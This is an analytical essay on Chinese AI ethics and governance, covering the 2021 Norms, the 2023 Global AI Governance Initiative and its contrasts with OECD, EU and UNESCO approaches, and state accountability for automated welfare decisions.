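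Ordinary administrative law offers the better remedy. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets people sue an agency that fails to pay a minimum living allowance or social insurance benefit it owes them. Automation can make such rights harder to use. Wang Bin, a doctoral student at Peking University's law school, found in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制* (2023) that people lacked easy ways to seek redress against algorithmic decisions by the government. In *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (2025), Zhang Qingbo, a law professor at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, proposes that automated systems inform people of their procedural rights and include a stage where officials hear them. Zhang also wants people to be able to refuse an automated decision and staff to check the results.

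These reforms would probably help an individual applicant a good deal, but they would do less to reveal the pattern. Each of the 400 people in South sees only their own refusal, and only someone with the figures for both districts can see that the system is failing one district.

### Do the rules bind the state?

The 2021 Norms bind neither companies nor the state, although one criticism of China's AI ethics is that it binds companies more. On paper, the Norms cover officials quite well. Under Article 7, those who manage AI should define the limits of their own power and must not use it improperly in ways that violate people's lawful rights.

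The criticism applies more strongly to the 2026 measures, which carry penalties. They hold universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible. The list ends with "and others", so it might include a government department that developed its own AI. A department that buys a finished product is harder to include, because the measures mainly cover research and development. In the example, the company would face review for building the system, but the welfare office might face none for using it.

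The government has rules for its own use of AI. A guide from the internet regulator, which CSET translated as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, encourages government offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting. It warns them against careless adoption and urges lower levels of government to share the systems of higher levels. According to CSET, the guide does not specify how an office should choose a model, although that choice could decide whether the people of South get paid.

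A 2022 case in Henan province shows how effective Article 7 was in practice. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to move about freely. Depositors at several troubled rural banks in Henan found their codes had turned red. In *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究* (2024), Liang Xin and Liu Tianying of Shanghai Jiao Tong University studied 9,328 posts about the affair on the social network Weibo. They found a sudden and mostly negative reaction, and called for clearer limits on the power of algorithms in official decisions.

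The Norms had been in effect for about nine months and already prohibited this kind of abuse. Local disciplinary authorities punished five officials after a public outcry. So the state can hold its own people to account, but here it did so through its disciplinary system. The Norms gave the depositors no procedure they could start themselves.

Audits could fill part of this gap, because an auditor who compared North with South would quickly find the problem. *算法行政问责的机制与评估*, a Chinese study of 40 European and American policies on government algorithms, identifies eight ways of holding agencies to account, including ethics rules, impact assessments, audits, independent oversight bodies and power to suspend a system. The study finds that the policies often provide too little information and too weak an incentive to comply, and it argues that China's arrangements need systematic development.

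No School author is known to have replied to this criticism. An official's best answer is probably that the courts and Party discipline already hold government offices to account, and that AI ethics rules need not repeat those controls. That answer is fair in the Henan case, where officials abused their power and the victims knew it. It is much weaker for the 400 people in South, most of whom would not know that the system was at fault.

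## The 2023 Initiative and the contrast with Western approaches

The 2021 Norms and the 2026 review measures apply inside China, but China wrote the 2023 Initiative for other governments. Xi announced it on October 18, 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. In the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text as a General Assembly document. The Initiative is a list of nonbinding suggestions.

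### What China proposes

The official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), contains eleven proposals. These are the main ones:

- **People-centered AI:** AI should increase the wellbeing of humanity, provided that society stays secure and humanity's rights and interests are safe.
- **AI for good:** Countries should follow international law and "humanity's common values", listed as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom.
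- **Sovereignty:** Suppliers of AI to another country should obey its laws. Nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's politics.
- **Equal rights:** Every country may develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. China opposes exclusive groups based on ideology, technological monopolies, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.
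- **Testing by risk:** Governments should test AI according to how risky it is, and AI should always remain under human control.
- **The United Nations:** Developing countries should have more say, and governments should discuss an international AI institution within the UN.

Other proposals cover privacy, bias, ethical review, open-source AI and restraint in military uses. The ministry's Chinese text is slightly stricter on sovereignty than the English, adding that suppliers should accept the jurisdiction of the other country's law.

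### What comes from domestic ethics

The 2021 Norms already contained much of this, including ethical review, clear responsibilities and the demand that developers avoid bias. Sheehan (2024), in the Carnegie Endowment article *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, traces the line about human control to the Norms as well. Xi put the authority of the top leadership behind that line by repeating it in the Initiative.

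The new material mostly concerns relations between states: sovereignty, supply chains, exclusive groups and the UN. The Initiative still opposes discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender, but it also extends fairness to states, demanding equal rights, opportunities and rules "for all countries".

Unlike the Norms, the Initiative contains no right to refuse or stop an AI service, although one would have been easy to include.

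The wording of "people-centered" supports the same reading. The Chinese text uses *yi ren wei ben*, which puts human beings first, but the rest of the sentence names *renlei* (人类), humankind as a whole, as the beneficiary. The phrase for the "rights and interests of humanity" is *renlei quanyi* (人类权益). The usual term for human rights, *renquan* (人权), does not appear in the Initiative. An unofficial translation printed with *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (2024), a collection of Chinese scholars' comments on the Initiative, has "human rights and interests", which an English reader could easily mistake for a commitment to human rights.

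### What School authors write about the West

Chinese writers often contrast China's approach with a Western one on four points: shared benefit versus profit, development versus containment, equality of states versus dominance, and plural civilizations versus a single set of values. On the available evidence, the School's scholars draw this contrast only in part.

Li Shenglong is a professor in the School's economics department. In *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), published in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*, Li supports people-centered development and AI for good, and mentions the 2021 Norms once, in a list of policy documents. Li comes closest to contrasting Chinese and Western approaches when discussing containment. Li wants China to rely less on foreign chips and basic software, to protect its "digital sovereignty",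 and to help the world avoid technological fragmentation and "blockades". Li also writes that major countries are trying to seize the dominant position in technology, but names no Western country or law.

Li's article hardly fits the contrast on profit. Li opens with forecasts of AI investment and argues for better governance partly because it would make companies more confident about investing. Li also hopes that governance will increase China's "discourse power", meaning its influence over how the world talks about AI and writes the rules. This ambition to compete with the dominant countries is compatible with wanting equality but isn't the same thing. Some of the safety tools Li recommends, such as value alignment and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), are familiar from Western AI laboratories.

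Wang Yukai, who also has a School byline, published *全球AI治理面临的共同议题及应对策略* in 2026. Its abstract describes "fierce competition over international rules" and a widening digital divide as problems common to all countries. It credits China with helping to build a fairer system and blames nobody in particular. A search found no writing on AI by Wu Zhicheng or Chen Jimin, who study international strategy at the School, though either may well have published on it.

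### Zhang Dongdong's fuller version

Zhang Dongdong, who is a lecturer in Marxism at Dalian Maritime University and not a School author, sets out the contrast more fully. Zhang's *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* (2024) applies three of Xi's foreign-policy programs, on development, security and civilization, to AI.

On development, Zhang argues that Western countries equate progress with endless growth and expect everyone else to follow their path. Countries without computing power, data and skilled researchers fall further behind, and because they have little to invest, they also lack the means to help write the rules. On security, Zhang accuses the West of seeking "absolute security" for itself and its allies at other countries' expense. On civilization, Zhang says the United States writes Western values into AI rules and uses those rules to recruit allies against China. China's alternatives are common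 development, common security and dialogue between equal civilizations.

Zhang's account of development is the most persuasive part of the argument because it explains how a technical lead becomes a political one. The rest is less careful, since Zhang relies mainly on other Chinese scholars to describe Western views and treats "the West" as nearly a single actor, despite conceding that Western groups rank their values differently.

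Other Chinese writing separates the American and European approaches. The abstract of *大国博弈下的人工智能不平等* describes an American policy of using technological superiority to put America first, and a European policy of strict regulation. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), of Tsinghua University, argues that defining AI's risks has itself become a form of competition. Dong says that American talk of existential risk draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems, while European talk of trustworthy AI makes use of Europe's experience in regulation. Dong says that China's description of AI safety as a global public good likewise challenges Western dominance. Dong's argument is more useful here than Zhang's because Dong applies the same suspicion to China.

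### Testing the four claims

Three documents make a reasonable test of this contrast. The OECD AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are non-binding recommendations from an organization of mostly rich countries. The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. China was one of them and the United States was not a member at the time, so it would be odd to call the Recommendation Western.

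The OECD, EU and UNESCO texts all put human beings at the center. The OECD's original list had a principle on "human-centred values and fairness", the EU wrote "human-centric" AI into the purpose of its Act, and UNESCO's text starts from human dignity and human rights. In June 2019, four years before the Initiative, Xi and the other G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. Calling China's approach "people-centered" therefore does not by itself distinguish it from any of the three.

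The contrast between **shared benefit and profit** does not hold for the OECD text, which recommends that governments and companies pursue inclusive growth and reduce inequality. It holds better for the EU Act, which covers safety and rights but contains little about spreading the gains. But the Initiative has no mechanism for limiting profit either, and Li's hopes for investment suggest that a School economist sees no conflict between profit and public benefit.

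The contrast of **development against containment** is largely accurate about the United States. American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and Washington tightened them on October 17, 2023, the day before Xi announced the Initiative. American officials say the aim is to slow China's military use of AI, but the controls inevitably also affect civilian developers. None of the three ethics texts contains anything similar, so this is a complaint about American trade policy. *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026), a commentary for *China Daily*, uses recent US policies as its point of comparison, which is fairer than using Western ethics in general. China also tightened its own export controls on rare earths in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its objection to disrupting supply chains.

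**Equality of states against dominance** is the best of the four claims. Poorer countries had almost no part in writing the OECD Principles and no vote on the EU Act, yet a Kenyan company that sells AI in Europe has to follow the Act. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of the seven non-UN international AI initiatives it examined. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, warns in the collection on the Initiative that AI must not become a winner-takes-all contest that widens the gap between North and South. This worry is legitimate, and Western governments can't answer it by showing that their principles are good.

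China has its own interest in arguing that more countries should have a say in international rule-making. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being excluded from it, and counts this among the possible reasons why China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a 2023 summit in Britain. The argument could still be right even though China would benefit from it.

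Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, doubts that China means what it says about inclusion, because China stays out of agreements made elsewhere. One of Wang's examples, the Council of Europe's AI convention, is weak evidence because China does not belong to the Council. China's refusal in September 2024 to endorse a plan for the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries backed in Seoul, is stronger evidence. But the United States joined China in staying out of a similar declaration in early 2026.

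The principle of sovereignty is also hard to reconcile with the claim about Western dominance. If suppliers must obey the law of every country they sell to, Chinese companies must obey the EU Act in Europe. The Initiative therefore supports the EU's right to make the rules that Zhang Dongdong would describe as Western dominance.

The contrast between **plural civilizations and one set of values** is difficult to draw because China also believes that some values are universal. It appeals to humanity's common values, which include democracy and freedom. The disagreement is over who may interpret them. Zhang Dongdong looks for common ground in UNESCO's Recommendation, whose values include human rights, diversity and peaceful societies, and says it offers a universal framework. If so, very different governments have already agreed on quite a lot.

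Pluralism in this sense also applies between states and does little for minorities within them. Wang cites Australian Strategic Policy Institute research that found China was using language models in minority languages to extend its surveillance of ethnic minorities. The principle that every civilization deserves respect does not help a Tibetan who objects, because the Initiative treats the state as the civilization's representative.

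### Rights and remedies against the state

The differences are larger when an individual has a complaint against a government. Wang argues that Chinese proposals put the state first and give little attention to individual rights or to bodies outside government. This slightly overstates the neglect of outside bodies, because the Initiative welcomes companies, civil organizations and individuals as participants, though it gives them no particular powers. Wang is mostly correct about individual rights. The Initiative protects privacy and opposes discrimination, but contains no commitment to freedom of expression or access to information.

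In the earlier invented example, a city's AI system wrongly refused welfare to 500 people. The EU Act would classify that system as high-risk because it decides who is eligible for public benefits. The welfare office would have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and a person refused welfare could ask for an explanation of the system's part in the decision. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so these protections may be delayed.

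Chinese law is closer to this than the usual contrast suggests. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which also covers state bodies, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them and refuse a decision made by automation alone. In both places, an applicant would probably have to use ordinary administrative law to get the money.

The bigger difference is that EU courts can strike down a measure that violates fundamental rights, while Chinese courts work under the Party's leadership and cannot overturn a law as unconstitutional. A claimant in South might win a case about one unpaid benefit in either system, but a challenge to the whole policy would be much more likely to succeed in Europe.

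The EU's AI Act has gaps too. It does not apply to AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so a person under surveillance by an intelligence service would have to rely on other laws for protection. It also lets the police use live facial recognition in some circumstances.

Citizens can also influence AI by opposing it before it harms them. China Media Project (2026) describes a *People's Daily* front page from August 17, 2026, with two matching columns, one on the benefits of China's AI policy at home and the other on its benefits to the world. The project's director, David Bandurski, notes that communities in the United States, Britain and Germany have fought against AI data centers, and thinks similar campaigns are unlikely in China, where AI comes as "a promise from on high". Public anger over the Henan health codes is a partial counterexample, since it preceded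 the punishment of officials. But those people were protesting against an abuse after it had happened, which is not the same as having a say in the policy.

### Zhang Donggang's essay and the encyclical

Surveillance is also the main issue in Introvigne's comparison of Zhang Donggang's *Study Times* essay of May 2026 with Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. Introvigne says the Pope judges technology by its effect on the human person, while Zhang judges it by how well it serves the Party's ideological project.

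In Introvigne's summary, Zhang describes AI as a new form of what Marx called the "general intellect", the knowledge of a whole society built into its machines. Zhang says that AI can help China organize its own system of knowledge, and that Marxism keeps AI aligned with the correct values. The Pope warns about "communities exposed to invasive surveillance" and about the power to profile people and to predict and influence what they do. Introvigne finds no comparable warning in Zhang's essay and thinks the omission is deliberate, because criticizing such systems would mean criticizing how China is governed.

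That inference is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because Zhang was writing about scholarship and the Pope about human dignity. Zhang, the Party secretary of a university, could have left surveillance out of an essay on the social sciences because it was off topic. Introvigne also states without evidence that no country uses AI for surveillance more deeply than China.

The Initiative would have suited Introvigne's purpose better. It is about AI ethics and covers privacy. It opposes the *illegal* collection of personal information but does not address surveillance that a government has made legal. UNESCO's Recommendation, which China adopted along with the other member states, rules out using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. A critic can therefore hold China to a standard it has accepted, without relying on the Pope's authority or a Western law.

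### Control of content

The clearest difference is in what an AI system may tell its users. Wang explains that China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to uphold core socialist values and prevent content that incites subversion or damages the country's image. The OECD Principles and the Initiative both oppose disinformation, but OECD governments added in the 2024 revision that efforts to counter it must respect freedom of expression. Without that condition, a government can treat criticism as disinformation.

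Chinese models can carry China's speech restrictions into other countries. This weakens a defense that supporters of the Chinese rules could offer, that every country restricts some speech and that the Initiative lets other governments decide for themselves rather than adopt core socialist values. Many Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and adapt them, and they are cheap to run, so they are probably the most practical form of the shared benefit that China promises to poorer countries. Wang reports an earlier China Media Project study of a Ugandan chatbot built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

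This is only one chatbot, and the local developers' training data may explain some of the softening. Developers can try to retrain a model to remove its bias, though Wang notes that some companies tried this with DeepSeek and failed. The Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate opinion in other countries, and China could argue that nobody intended to manipulate Ugandans. But a Ugandan voter who asks the chatbot about the government would get much the same answer whatever the intention.
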